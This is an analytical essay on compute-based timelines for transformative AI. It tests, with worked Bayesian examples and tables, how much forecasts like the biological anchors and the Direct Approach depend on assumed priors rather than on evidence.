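# Testing whether compute-based AI timeline forecasts are driven by priors or by evidence

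## How a compute-based forecast gets from an assumed requirement to a date

To make a compute-based forecast, a forecaster assumes how much computation it would take to train an AI system that reaches some milestone, then estimates when a developer will have that much. The usual milestone is transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report is the best-known forecast of this kind.

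Nobody knows the compute requirement, so forecasters express their beliefs about it as a probability distribution, often a very wide one. Critics have complained that the resulting date is just that distribution restated. In a simplified model, anyone can check by hand how far this is true.

### Training compute and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Analysts usually count only the final run, which produces the finished model, and leave out the experiments before it. Leaving them out can change how two models compare. According to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI likely used more compute to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included.

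When a developer doesn't publish a model's training compute, outsiders can often estimate it from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak speed and the running time, then by the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, which Epoch AI puts at 30–50% for large runs. At 40%, for instance, 200,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second each need about 145 days to perform 10^27 FLOP in total.

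Numbers this large are easier to handle as logarithms. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 10^27 and 10^32 are five OOMs apart, and growth of 0.7 OOMs a year means multiplying by about five each year.

A count of raw operations is incomplete because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives the standard correction, which is to multiply training compute by the gain in efficiency to get effective compute. If a new method needs only a third as many operations as the old one, a run of 10^26 FLOP with the new method counts as 3 × 10^26 of effective compute. The scale needs a reference point, since "10^32 FLOP" is a different requirement with 2020 algorithms than with 2026 algorithms. The examples below use today's algorithms as the reference point.

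### From requirement to date

A compute-based forecast combines a distribution over the effective compute that TAI requires with a projection of how much effective compute the largest training run will have in each future year. It matches each possible requirement to the date on which the projection reaches it.

In the simplest case, the assumed requirement is a single value. If TAI requires 10^32 FLOP, the largest run today could use 10^27, and effective compute grows by 1.1 OOMs a year, then the gap is 5 OOMs and would take about 4.5 years to close (5 / 1.1).

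A forecaster who is uncertain about the requirement can replace the single value with a bell curve over its base-10 logarithm, centred on 32 with a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude. The same division then converts each point on the curve into a date. The median date stays 4.5 years away. The 10th percentile of the requirement, about 10^28.2, is reached in about one year, and the 90th percentile, about 10^35.8, in about eight. About 5% of the curve lies below 10^27, which developers have already reached, so the forecaster has to decide how to treat that part.

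With steady growth, the distribution over dates has the same shape as the distribution over requirements. Only the units change, so a standard deviation of 3 OOMs becomes one of 2.7 years. Published models are more complicated and usually include uncertainty about growth rates as well, but they use the requirement distribution in much the same way. This helps explain why people started asking how much of the forecast came from anything other than that distribution.

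### Current figures for the projection

The 10^27 and the 1.1 in the example are rounded but based on real figures. The largest known training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 0.3 OOMs below 10^27. Transformer's article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that in late 2025 Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, expected no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

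Many frontier models use far less than 10^27 FLOP. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took under 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported this at once in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, an outsider replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, thought the statement was consistent with higher figures for Anthropic's biggest models. He guessed something like 1.5 × 10^27 for the one whose pretraining the company has postponed until January 2027. Still, 10^27 looks about right for what a leading developer could do in one run now, but an OOM or more too high for much of what developers release. In the example, an error of one OOM in the starting point moves the date by eleven months.

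Growth in compute is better documented. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, shows that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. It also shows training costs rising 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rising 49% a year. Together, those two rates would increase compute 5.2-fold a year, which is consistent with the fivefold figure and implies that most of the growth has come from spending more money.

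That is one reason to doubt that the trend will continue. Sales of AI computing power are growing 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 OOMs, and the leading developers have outpaced that by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that they cannot do so forever. Training runs have also been getting longer, and Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If growth in compute fell from 0.7 to 0.4 OOMs a year, the 4.5 years in the example would become about 6.3. However, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* judged that runs of around 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly where the current trend leads, will likely be possible by 2030.

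Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. The remaining 0.4 OOMs a year in the example fits an older estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 4.3 OOMs over eleven years. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed key innovations one by one from small models to find the sources of that gain, and could account for less than a factor of ten. They attribute much of the rest to a few changes whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Ho gives the resulting rate as 2.23-fold a year for runs of around 10^23 FLOP. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a second paper from Gundlach's group, estimates about threefold a year from the falling prices of running open models.

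Other estimates of algorithmic progress are far higher. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, though Ho says the answer might change from day to day. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figure here, but it measures how quickly the cost of matching an existing capability falls, which may not match the pace at the frontier. The table shows the example recalculated with each estimate added to 0.7 OOMs of growth in compute.

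| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Factor per year | OOMs per year | Total with compute growth | Years from 10^27 to 10^32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, low end | 2 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.23 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 4.8 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | 0.48 | 1.18 | 4.2 |
| Ho, best guess | 10 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 2.9 |
| Ho, high end | 50 | 1.70 | 2.40 | 2.1 |
| MIRI | 60 | 1.76 | 2.46 | 2.0 |

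Adding algorithmic gains to compute growth is questionable because it assumes the gains arrive every year, whatever happens to compute. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the large gains appear only in large runs, a slowdown in compute would slow algorithmic progress too.

According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued in December 2026 that algorithmic progress now dominates the growth in capability, so a run's total compute is a far worse guide to a model's ability than its pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) explains that pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text before the later stages of training. A forecaster can account for algorithmic progress by working in effective compute. But most of the projection then rests on that progress, its worst-measured term, and the date depends a good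 deal on judgement even apart from the assumed requirement.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

In Bayesian statistics, the prior is the distribution a forecaster holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. The likelihood is how probable that evidence would be under each possible value of the unknown quantity. The posterior is the distribution the forecaster should hold afterwards, found by multiplying the prior by the likelihood at each value and rescaling the results to sum to one.

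Suppose the requirement is 10^28, 10^32 or 10^36 FLOP, with prior probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The mean exponent is 32. A model trained with 10^27 FLOP then passes a demanding test of research skill. The forecaster judges that the chance of this was 60% if the requirement is 10^28, 30% if it is 10^32, and 10% if it is 10^36.

| Requirement | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
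| 10^28 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.150 | 0.46 |
| 10^32 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.46 |
| 10^36 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.08 |

The average exponent falls to about 30.5, and at 1.1 OOMs a year the average date moves from 4.5 years away to 3.1. This shift came from the ratio between the likelihoods. If the forecaster had put the chance of passing at 30% in all three cases, the posterior would have equalled the prior, however impressive the test result looked. The likelihoods are also judgements, since no experiment measures how well a 10^27 model should do on a test if TAI needs 10^36.

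### Three charges against a forecast

People who call a forecast "driven by its priors" may mean any of three things, and one can be true of a model even if the others are not.

They may mean that the forecast is sensitive to the prior, so that a different but defensible starting distribution would have given a noticeably different date. Changing the prior while keeping the evidence fixed tests this. A second forecaster in the example might start with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, for an average exponent of 34. The same test result and likelihoods lower that average to 32. The first forecaster now expects TAI in 3.1 years and the second in 4.5, so the choice of prior still matters a great deal.

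They may instead mean that the data barely update the prior, which is a comparison between a forecaster's prior and that same forecaster's posterior. This isn't true of either person in the example, since the test result moved one by 1.5 OOMs and the other by 2. In the reverse case, the data don't move the forecasts, but the forecasters agree anyway. For example, someone estimating the chance of rain on a date six months away will quote the historical average for that time of year, and today's barometer reading won't change it. Rival forecasters would hardly disagree, because a long record leaves little room for a different prior.

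The third charge is that the structure of the model fixes the answer whatever the data. For example, a model could keep the starting growth rate of 1.1 OOMs a year but assume that AI speeds up AI research, so that the rate rises in inverse proportion to the time remaining before a fixed date five years away. After *t* years the exponent of effective compute is 27 + 5.5 × ln(5/(5 − *t*)), which goes to infinity at year five. A requirement of 10^32 is then met in 3.0 years, and one of 10^42 in 4.7. The extra ten OOMs add less than two years, compared with nine under steady growth, and no evidence about the requirement can push the date past year five. Critics of the timeline models behind AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, made a similar charge.

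Someone who varied only the requirement prior in the accelerating model would see the date hardly move and might mistakenly call the forecast robust. But this test doesn't vary the growth-curve assumption that determines the date.

None of the three is automatically a fault. When evidence is thin, the posterior should be close to the prior. A prior comes before only the evidence in question, and it may already reflect plenty of earlier evidence, as the rain forecaster's does. For TAI, there is no record of how much compute past transformative systems needed, so the distribution depends on the arguments for it, and a reader who rejects those arguments has little reason to accept the date.

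How much the assumed requirement matters also depends on what the forecast is used for. With growth of 1.1 OOMs a year, a requirement of 10^29 FLOP puts TAI 1.8 years away and one of 10^35 puts it 7.3 years away. That difference matters a lot to a developer choosing what to build next year, but a government deciding whether to have a plan in place within the decade would get the same answer from both forecasts.

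## What the available evidence can change in the requirement distribution

Nobody can measure the compute requirement for TAI until someone meets it, so all the evidence about it is indirect. The simplest evidence is that TAI hasn't arrived, even though developers have already used about 10^27 FLOP in a single training run. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times estimate that OpenAI used nearly that much to train GPT-6 Astra.

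### What TAI's absence rules out

Statisticians call an observation censored when it shows only that a quantity lies beyond some point. Let *r* be the base-10 logarithm of the requirement, *f*(*r*) the prior density, and *F*(*r*) the prior probability that the requirement is *r* or lower. Let *c* be the logarithm of the most compute anyone has tried. In the simplest treatment, TAI would certainly have arrived by now if *r* were at or below *c*, and certainly not if *r* were above it. The likelihood of its absence is then 0 up to *c* and 1 beyond. Multiplying by the prior wipes out everything up to *c* and leaves a total probability of 1 − *F*(*c*), so rescaling gives

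posterior(*r*) = *f*(*r*) / (1 − *F*(*c*)) for *r* > *c*, and zero otherwise.

The update divides the prior density *f* at every surviving value by the same number, so for any two values *a* and *b* above *c*, the posterior odds equal the prior odds, *f*(*a*)/*f*(*b*). If 10^30 and 10^36 are both above *c*, a forecaster who thought 10^30 twice as likely as 10^36 before the update will think the same afterward.

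In the earlier bell-curve example, cutting off the 5% of probability below 10^27 moves the median from 10^32 to 10^32.2, which delays the median date by two months. The effect gets larger if compute keeps growing and TAI still does not appear.

| Largest run so far, without TAI | Prior probability removed | Median of what remains | Median date, in years from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 5% | 10^32.2 | 4.7 |
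| 10^29 | 16% | 10^32.6 | 5.1 |
| 10^31 | 37% | 10^33.4 | 5.9 |
| 10^33 | 63% | 10^34.7 | 7.0 |

The forecaster does learn something in the later rows, but where the median goes next depends entirely on the prior's shape above the cutoff. If two people disagree about whether 10^33 or 10^38 is more likely, seeing a run of 10^31 fall short won't change how much they disagree about that.

Some published priors are so high that the absence of TAI so far doesn't change them. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a central requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP and a range from 10^33 to 10^41, all far above any training run to date. It takes these figures from Cotra's biological anchors report. Cotra's own distribution is wider, with non-negligible probability from 10^24 to 10^50, according to Matthew Barnett's *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. Part of that distribution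 covered amounts of compute that developers had already used, so Cotra adjusted it slightly.

The cutoff also has to be on the same scale as the prior. If a forecaster stated the requirement in terms of 2023 algorithms, and efficiency has since risen threefold to tenfold a year, then a run of 10^27 FLOP today counts as 10^28.4 to 10^30 FLOP. For a bell curve centred on 10^32 in 2023 terms, the adjusted cutoff removes 12% to 25% of the probability instead of 5%.

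### Soft cutoffs

A sharp cutoff rests on the unsafe assumptions that any run with enough compute would have produced TAI and that everyone would have noticed. A developer may have had enough compute but wasted it on poor data or a bad training method. If there was a 30% chance of that for every requirement below 10^27, the likelihood of seeing no TAI is 0.3 below the cutoff instead of zero, and the bell curve keeps about 1.5% of its probability there. Above the cutoff, the likelihood is still 1, so the relative odds of different requirements don't change.

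People may also disagree about whether the milestone has been reached. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra likely marks the onset of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Meeting that definition is different from having an effect comparable to the industrial revolution. Such an effect could take years to show up, so today's economic statistics can't show whether an existing model was enough. Someone who gives a 10% chance that an existing model will turn out to be transformative should keep 10% of the probability below the cutoff, which is more than the 5% the prior put there in the example.

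A third way of softening the cutoff does change the odds above it. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, had a prior that gave noticeable weight to requirements below 10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time. They disliked a sharp cutoff because it makes the density jump from zero to a positive value at 10^25. They thought most people who saw 10^25 FLOP produce nothing near TAI would also come to doubt slightly higher requirements.

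They found no principled way to do this and settled on a model in which TAI arrives at random, at a yearly rate that rises with compute. In Epoch AI's interactive version of their forecast, the requirement is the level of compute at which TAI would take one year to arrive on average. If the requirement is *R*, the yearly rate at compute *C* is (*C*/*R*)^0.3. The model simplifies the history of AI to eight years at 10^17 FLOP, two at 10^23 and one at 10^25. The chance of no TAI over those 11 years is e^(−*S*), where *S* is the sum of each period's length times its rate. The table gives this chance for several requirements, first with the exponent of 0.3 and then, for comparison, with an exponent of 1.

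| Requirement | Chance of no TAI, exponent 0.3 | Chance of no TAI, exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 5% | under 1% |
| 10^25 | 22% | 36% |
| 10^26 | 46% | 90% |
| 10^28 | 82% | over 99% |
| 10^30 | 95% | over 99% |
| 10^35 | over 99% | over 99% |

With the exponent Epoch AI chose, the absence of TAI so far roughly halves the odds of a 10^26 requirement against a 10^35 one, but lowers the odds of a 10^30 requirement by only about 5%. Epoch AI fixed the exponent without using data, on the grounds that it only sets the amount of smoothing. That is true, but the amount of smoothing determines how much the odds fall for requirements within about three orders of magnitude of the largest run.

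The formula also leaves out the evidence that motivates it. The observation that 10^25 FLOP produced "nothing near TAI" describes how capable the models were, but the formula only uses whether TAI arrived. If a 10^27 FLOP run produces a model that its developer is willing to call AGI but that falls short of TAI, the same intuition should raise the odds of requirements slightly above 10^27, yet the formula would still lower them.

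### An upper bound from scaling laws

If a forecaster could show that some amount of compute would be enough, that would rule out every requirement above that amount. As with a lower bound, the remaining values would keep the same odds relative to one another.

Barnett and Besiroglu looked for such a bound in the way language models improve with size, a method they call the Direct Approach. A language model learns to predict the next token, meaning a word or piece of a word, and its loss measures how badly it does so. Barnett and Besiroglu used a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022:

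*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *E* is the loss that no amount of training removes, which Barnett and Besiroglu treat as the inherent unpredictability of human writing. On that assumption, the rest of the loss is the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's text differs statistically from human text. It is also the average evidence per token that an ideal judge would gain about whether a person or the model wrote a passage.

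An ideal judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% confident needs about 1.76/KL tokens on average. Real judges miss most of the clues, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply that by a "slowdown" factor, *S*. The result is what they call the model's k-performance:

*k* ≈ 1.76 × *S* / KL

Epoch AI illustrates this with chess. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's, the program is probably about as good as a grandmaster, since few games last that long. For TAI, it uses scientific papers. If experts can't tell a model's papers from real ones within the length of a paper, the model should be at least as competent as the scientists who wrote the real ones. But a model could do excellent science in a style nobody would mistake for a human's, so the answer is only an upper bound.

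To calculate the compute requirement, one chooses *k* and *S*, solves for the KL divergence, and uses the scaling law to find how large a training run would achieve it. With Epoch AI's central values (*A* = 306, *B* = 411, α = 0.34, β = 0.28) and the best split between parameters and data, the KL divergence is roughly 716 × (*C*/6)^−0.154, where *C* is training compute in FLOP. Because the exponent is small, cutting the divergence tenfold takes 6.5 more OOMs of compute. The next table applies this formula to a paper of 5,600 tokens, the length Epoch AI gives as typical, at the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles of Epoch AI's distribution for the slowdown factor.

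| Slowdown factor | Tokens an ideal judge would need | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| 9.84 | 569 | 10^35.7 |
| 53.1 | 105 | 10^31.0 |
| 290 | 19 | 10^26.1 |

The compute bound shifts by almost ten orders of magnitude depending on how perceptive human judges are, which nobody had measured. Epoch AI took its distribution for this slowdown factor from an internal poll and called the factor perhaps the most subjective input. The poll also supplied the length of text, with an 80% interval from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which shifts the bound by another 13 orders of magnitude.

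The scaling law is based on real data, but it isn't known precisely enough to determine the compute requirement either. Epoch AI assigns α and β a standard deviation of 0.05 each. Lowering both by that much, while keeping the middle row's other values, raises the required compute from 10^31.0 to 10^36.9 FLOP. This exaggerates the uncertainty, because the altered curve would predict more than three times as much excess loss as the central one even at 10^23 FLOP, where developers could check the prediction. A proper fit would adjust *A* and *B* to compensate.

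Barnett also tried a shortcut in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, a blog post introducing the method. Under this shortcut, someone who thinks that Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues' largest model, could reason coherently over a tweet but not over a short blog post should put the slowdown factor at 10 or more but below 50. This type of reasoning convinced Barnett that 10^40 FLOP was a reasonable hard upper bound on the requirement, with a central range of 10^30 to 10^35 using 2022 algorithms. That bound removes less than half a percent of the example's bell curve, but much more of a distribution like Cotra's, which runs to 10^50.

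### From an upper bound to an estimate

An upper bound can't be used as a requirement distribution without some guess about how far below it the requirement lies. In July 2023 Epoch AI added such a guess by scaling the distribution by 5/7 around 10^25 FLOP, on the view that the bound was unlikely to be more than a few OOMs too high. With the median text length of about 21,000 tokens and the median slowdown factor, the formula gives 10^34.7, and the scaling brings this down to 10^31.9. No measurement supports the 5/7 fraction, but it lowers the result by nearly three OOMs, or two and a half years at 1.1 OOMs a year.

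The revision log lists other changes to the requirement, including an August 2023 bug fix for simulations that had produced extremely low values. Most of the remaining revisions concern the projection. Epoch AI replaced a staff poll on algorithmic progress with an estimate from computer vision, then revised its growth rates for both algorithms and investment. In January 2024 it stopped forcing the probabilities of arrival this century to add up to one. The published version has a median arrival year of 2029, with a 10th percentile of 2025 and a 90th of 2084. Epoch AI describes this as an extrapolation, not its authors' all-things-considered view.

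Nuño Sempere liked the approach. His *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) describes the output as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional mainly on scaling laws continuing to hold. He was less happy with the slowdown factor, because judges who knew they were slow could correct for it, and real judges probably also make mistakes, taking some clues as evidence for the wrong answer. Another assumption is that the evidence builds up gradually, so that judges stop just as they reach their threshold. A model that writes almost perfectly but occasionally makes a revealing error, like an image generator that draws a bad hand, would violate this assumption.

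A harder problem is that the scaling law comes from internet text. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) notes that standard scaling laws apply only to the distribution of text they were fitted on. It also finds that losses on different datasets are related by shifted power laws, so a law for scientific writing could perhaps be derived from existing results. That wouldn't answer the objection, from a commenter on Barnett's post, that important papers go beyond everything written before and that the method might measure only how well a model rehashes what is known. Barnett basically agreed with the commenter's criticisms but didn't think any of them devastating. He had already written that the approach would most likely be useless for forecasting TAI, though he thought the existing models were probably worse.

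The Direct Approach has the advantage of being testable. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them to judge, quickly and with well-calibrated confidence, whether a person wrote it. Comparing their speed with an ideal judge's would give the slowdown factor and show whether it is constant across kinds of text, as the method requires. They also suggested predicting the compute needed for tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, then comparing the predictions with the compute those games actually took. They reported no results from either test. Until results are available, the method relies on two polled numbers and a fraction to convert a well-measured curve into a compute requirement.

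### Benchmarks and time horizons

The relative odds of two requirements that are both well above today's compute can still change if the performance of today's models indicates how far they are from the capability being forecast. Benchmark scores and time horizons are the obvious candidates for such evidence. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with 50% success, measured by how long they take a skilled human.

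The relation between compute and benchmark scores is fairly tractable. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that a simple power law describes how accuracy on several popular benchmarks improves with the training budget when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed. Predicting accuracy directly extrapolated better than predicting the loss first and then accuracy from the loss, because errors compound over the two steps. This counts against the Direct Approach, which also goes through the loss. A forecaster can therefore hope to learn how much compute a given score requires, but estimating the requirement for TAI also takes an assumption about how scores relate to TAI.

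Suppose a model trained with 10^27 FLOP has a time horizon of 16 hours. To turn this into a compute requirement, a forecaster needs to know what horizon would count as TAI and how much effective compute each doubling of the horizon takes.

| Horizon that amounts to TAI | 0.4 OOMs per doubling | 0.8 OOMs per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 10^28.4 | 10^29.7 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 10^31.1 | 10^35.2 |

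The four answers span almost seven OOMs, and all of them fit the same test result. Past models provide some evidence about how much compute a doubling of the horizon takes, at least if that amount stays constant, which some forecasters dispute. They don't help with the choice between a month and ten years, because there is no example that pairs a known horizon with a known TAI requirement. The forecaster has to supply a distribution over that choice, so the link is in this sense a second prior, and its spread passes directly into the posterior.

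Compute may not affect this forecast at all. At 0.4 OOMs of compute per doubling and 1.1 OOMs of compute growth a year, the horizon doubles every 4.4 months. If the forecaster got the 0.4 by comparing the horizon trend with the compute trend, compute cancels out, and the ten-year horizon is 45 months away whatever units the intermediate steps use.

The evidence also depends on which tasks are measured. On software tasks whose results are easy to check, models can keep trying until they succeed, and Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that their horizons on these tasks have begun to grow faster than exponentially. It also argues that poor judgement and unrecognised mistakes still hold models back on many other kinds of work. A forecaster who thinks TAI mostly needs checkable software work will take a long horizon on these tasks as a sign that TAI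 is near, while one who thinks it needs judgement in messy situations may hardly change their forecast.

Tom Davidson's takeoff model, published by Open Philanthropy, explicitly estimates the "capabilities distance" between AI that could do 20% of human work and AI that could do all of it, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes the estimate as a distribution from 1 to 9 OOMs, densest around 4, built from a lot of "hand-wavy considerations". If researchers established that a model trained with 10^27 FLOP could do exactly 20% of the work, the requirement for doing all of it would be between 10^28 and 10^36 FLOP, most likely near 10^31. The measurement would fix the distribution's location, but its eight-OOM spread would come from Davidson's estimate of the distance. Two forecasters who accepted the measurement but put the distance at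 2 and 6 OOMs would still be 3.6 years apart.

Capability results are still useful. If a forecaster's link is wrong, it will eventually fail, for instance when models reach the month-long horizon and nothing transformative follows. Forecasters can test links to nearer milestones sooner, by checking whether scores at one level of compute predicted which practical jobs models could do at the next. If those predictions were usually right, forecasters would have a reason to trust the link for TAI, although going from nearer milestones to TAI would still be an extrapolation.

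### Are biological comparisons evidence?

Cotra's report and the models that borrow from it base their compute requirement on comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs or the computation evolution performed to produce one. The charge that the forecasts restate their assumptions depends partly on whether these comparisons are data or a way of picking a prior.

The brain and evolutionary comparisons are arguably evidence because they rest on facts about the world that could have turned out differently. The brain shows that a finite amount of computation can produce general intelligence. If neuroscientists found that brains perform a thousand times more computation than they thought, someone using the brain comparison would raise the requirement, and it would be odd to say that this person had merely changed their assumptions. The evolutionary comparison also resembles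 the Direct Approach, in that it starts with a process that worked and estimates how much computation repeating it would take.

The case against is that a fact about brains favours one compute requirement over another only if machine learning needs compute in some known proportion to what brains use, and no transformative system exists from which to learn that proportion. Eliezer Yudkowsky's dispute with Cotra, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reviews, is largely about whether such a proportion is informative at all. The history of brain comparisons isn't encouraging. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec used one in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, and by 1999 had moved the date to 2040. Barnett wrote in his comment on Cotra's report that before 2020 he had thought AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and that the report didn't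 substantially change this.

It seems best to split the comparison with the brain into evidence and priors. The estimate of the brain's computation is evidence, and revising it should move the forecast. The conversion from brain computation to training compute and the weight given to each comparison are priors, like the assumed link between a time horizon and TAI. These priors matter a great deal in Cotra's distribution, which covers more than 20 orders of magnitude.

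Davidson's model and *GATE* took their requirements from the same method as Cotra's, so when the three models give similar requirements, their agreement counts as only one judgement.

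## Varying the width of the prior

The absence of TAI so far rules out the lowest values in a requirement prior but doesn't change the relative odds of the higher ones, so the forecast then depends on the shape of what remains. Width, meaning the prior's standard deviation in OOMs, is the easiest part of that shape to vary. A forecaster usually has some argument for the centre, but it is hard to justify a width of 4 OOMs over 3 or 6. If the forecast date changes a lot between those widths, much of it comes from a poorly justified number.

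### The test on a bell curve

To run the test, a forecaster holds the evidence and the prior's centre fixed, changes the width, updates again and compares the results. In the running example, the prior is a bell curve centred on 10^32 FLOP, and the evidence is that runs of up to 10^27 FLOP have not produced TAI. With a sharp cutoff and a width of *s*, the posterior chance that the requirement lies in the next two OOMs, between 10^27 and 10^29, is

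(Φ(−3/*s*) − Φ(−5/*s*)) / (1 − Φ(−5/*s*))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The −3 and −5 are the distances from the centre to 29 and 27. With a width of 4 OOMs, this comes to (0.227 − 0.106) / 0.894, or about 14%. At 1.1 OOMs a year, that is the chance that developers reach the requirement within the next 22 months.

| Width (OOMs) | Prior removed by the cutoff | Chance in the next two OOMs | Posterior median | 90th percentile | Years to median | Years to 90th percentile |
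|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 6% | 10^32.0 | 10^34.6 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 11% | 14% | 10^32.5 | 10^37.4 | 5.0 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 20% | 13% | 10^33.5 | 10^40.4 | 5.9 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 27% | 12% | 10^34.7 | 10^43.6 | 7.0 | 15.1 |

As the prior widens, the near-term chance rises and then falls. A narrow prior puts very little probability as far from its centre as 10^28, so widening it at first moves probability into that region. Widening also flattens the curve, and eventually the probability is spread so thinly that every two-OOM stretch gets less. The height of a bell curve at a given distance from its centre is greatest when its width equals that distance. The middle of the range is 4 OOMs below the centre, so the prior puts the most probability there at a width of about 4. Rescaling after the cutoff moves the peak to a width of about 4.7, where the chance is just under 14%.

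Widening the prior always moves the median later. Before the cutoff, all four priors have the same median, 10^32. The cutoff removes a larger share of a wider prior, so the new median sits at a higher percentile of the original prior (the 55th at a width of 4 OOMs and the 63rd at 8). Any percentile above the 50th is also further from the centre when the prior is wider. For very wide priors, each additional OOM of width still adds about two-thirds of an OOM to the median. A forecaster who widens the prior out of modesty therefore ends up with a later median date, despite having learned nothing new about TAI.

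The width of the prior matters more for some outputs than for others. Changing it from 4 to 8 OOMs hardly changes the chance of TAI in the next 22 months, but it moves the median by two years and the 90th percentile by almost six years.

For comparison, if researchers could estimate the requirement directly and got 10^31 with a standard error of 2 OOMs, adding that estimate to the evidence would put the posterior median at 10^31.5 for a prior width of 2 and at 10^31.1 for a width of 8, a difference of less than five months in the forecast. With a direct estimate, widening the prior gives the data more influence and the median converges, but with only a lower bound, the median keeps changing as the prior widens.

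### Choosing what to hold fixed

Some forecasters would have better reasons to fix another part of the prior than to keep its centre at 10^32. One might be surest about the lower end, having studied current models and concluded that 10^27 FLOP had only a 5% chance of being enough. Another might be surest about the upper end, and think 10^40 FLOP is 95% likely to be enough. If either widens the prior while keeping that judgement, the centre has to move. The table gives the chance in the next two OOMs, followed by the posterior median.

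| Width (OOMs) | Centre stays at 10^32 | 5% stays below 10^27 | 95% stays below 10^40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6%, 10^32.0 | 22%, 10^30.4 | under 0.1%, 10^36.7 |
| 4 | 14%, 10^32.5 | 8%, 10^33.8 | 8%, 10^33.7 |
| 6 | 13%, 10^33.5 | 5%, 10^37.2 | 18%, 10^32.5 |
| 8 | 12%, 10^34.7 | 3%, 10^40.7 | 20%, 10^32.3 |

Widening the prior from 2 to 8 OOMs delays the median date by about nine years if the lower end is fixed, but brings it forward by four years if the upper end is fixed. A claim that the forecast is sensitive to the width of the prior is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which end was fixed. Someone who wanted a forecast to look fragile or robust could pick the version of the test that gave that result.

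I̶t̶ seems best to hold fixed whatever the forecaster has an argument for.

Someone who relies on an upper bound, as Barnett did with 10^40, should keep that bound fixed and widen the prior below it. Someone with no good argument for any of the three should vary the centre and the width together and report the whole range of dates. A width can also turn out to be too large to believe. For example, if 95% of the prior is below 10^40, a width of 8 OOMs puts the centre just under 10^27, so the forecaster would have had to believe there was about an even chance that existing compute was enough.

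### Flat priors and the climate-sensitivity dispute

These results do not require a bell curve. The next table repeats the test with flat priors, which spread probability evenly over a range of exponents and put none outside it. The flat priors are centred on 10^32 and have the same standard deviations as the bell curves.

| Width (OOMs) | Range of the flat prior | Chance in the next two OOMs | Posterior median |
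|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^28.5 to 10^35.5 | 7% | 10^32.0 |
| 4 | 10^25.1 to 10^38.9 | 17% | 10^33.0 |
| 6 | 10^21.6 to 10^42.4 | 13% | 10^34.7 |
| 8 | 10^18.1 to 10^45.9 | 11% | 10^36.4 |

The pattern is the same, but the median moves further. Once the range extends below the cutoff of 10^27, the posterior median is halfway between the cutoff and the upper limit on a logarithmic scale. Raising the upper limit by two orders of magnitude therefore raises the median by one, so the forecast date is only as well supported as the choice of upper limit.

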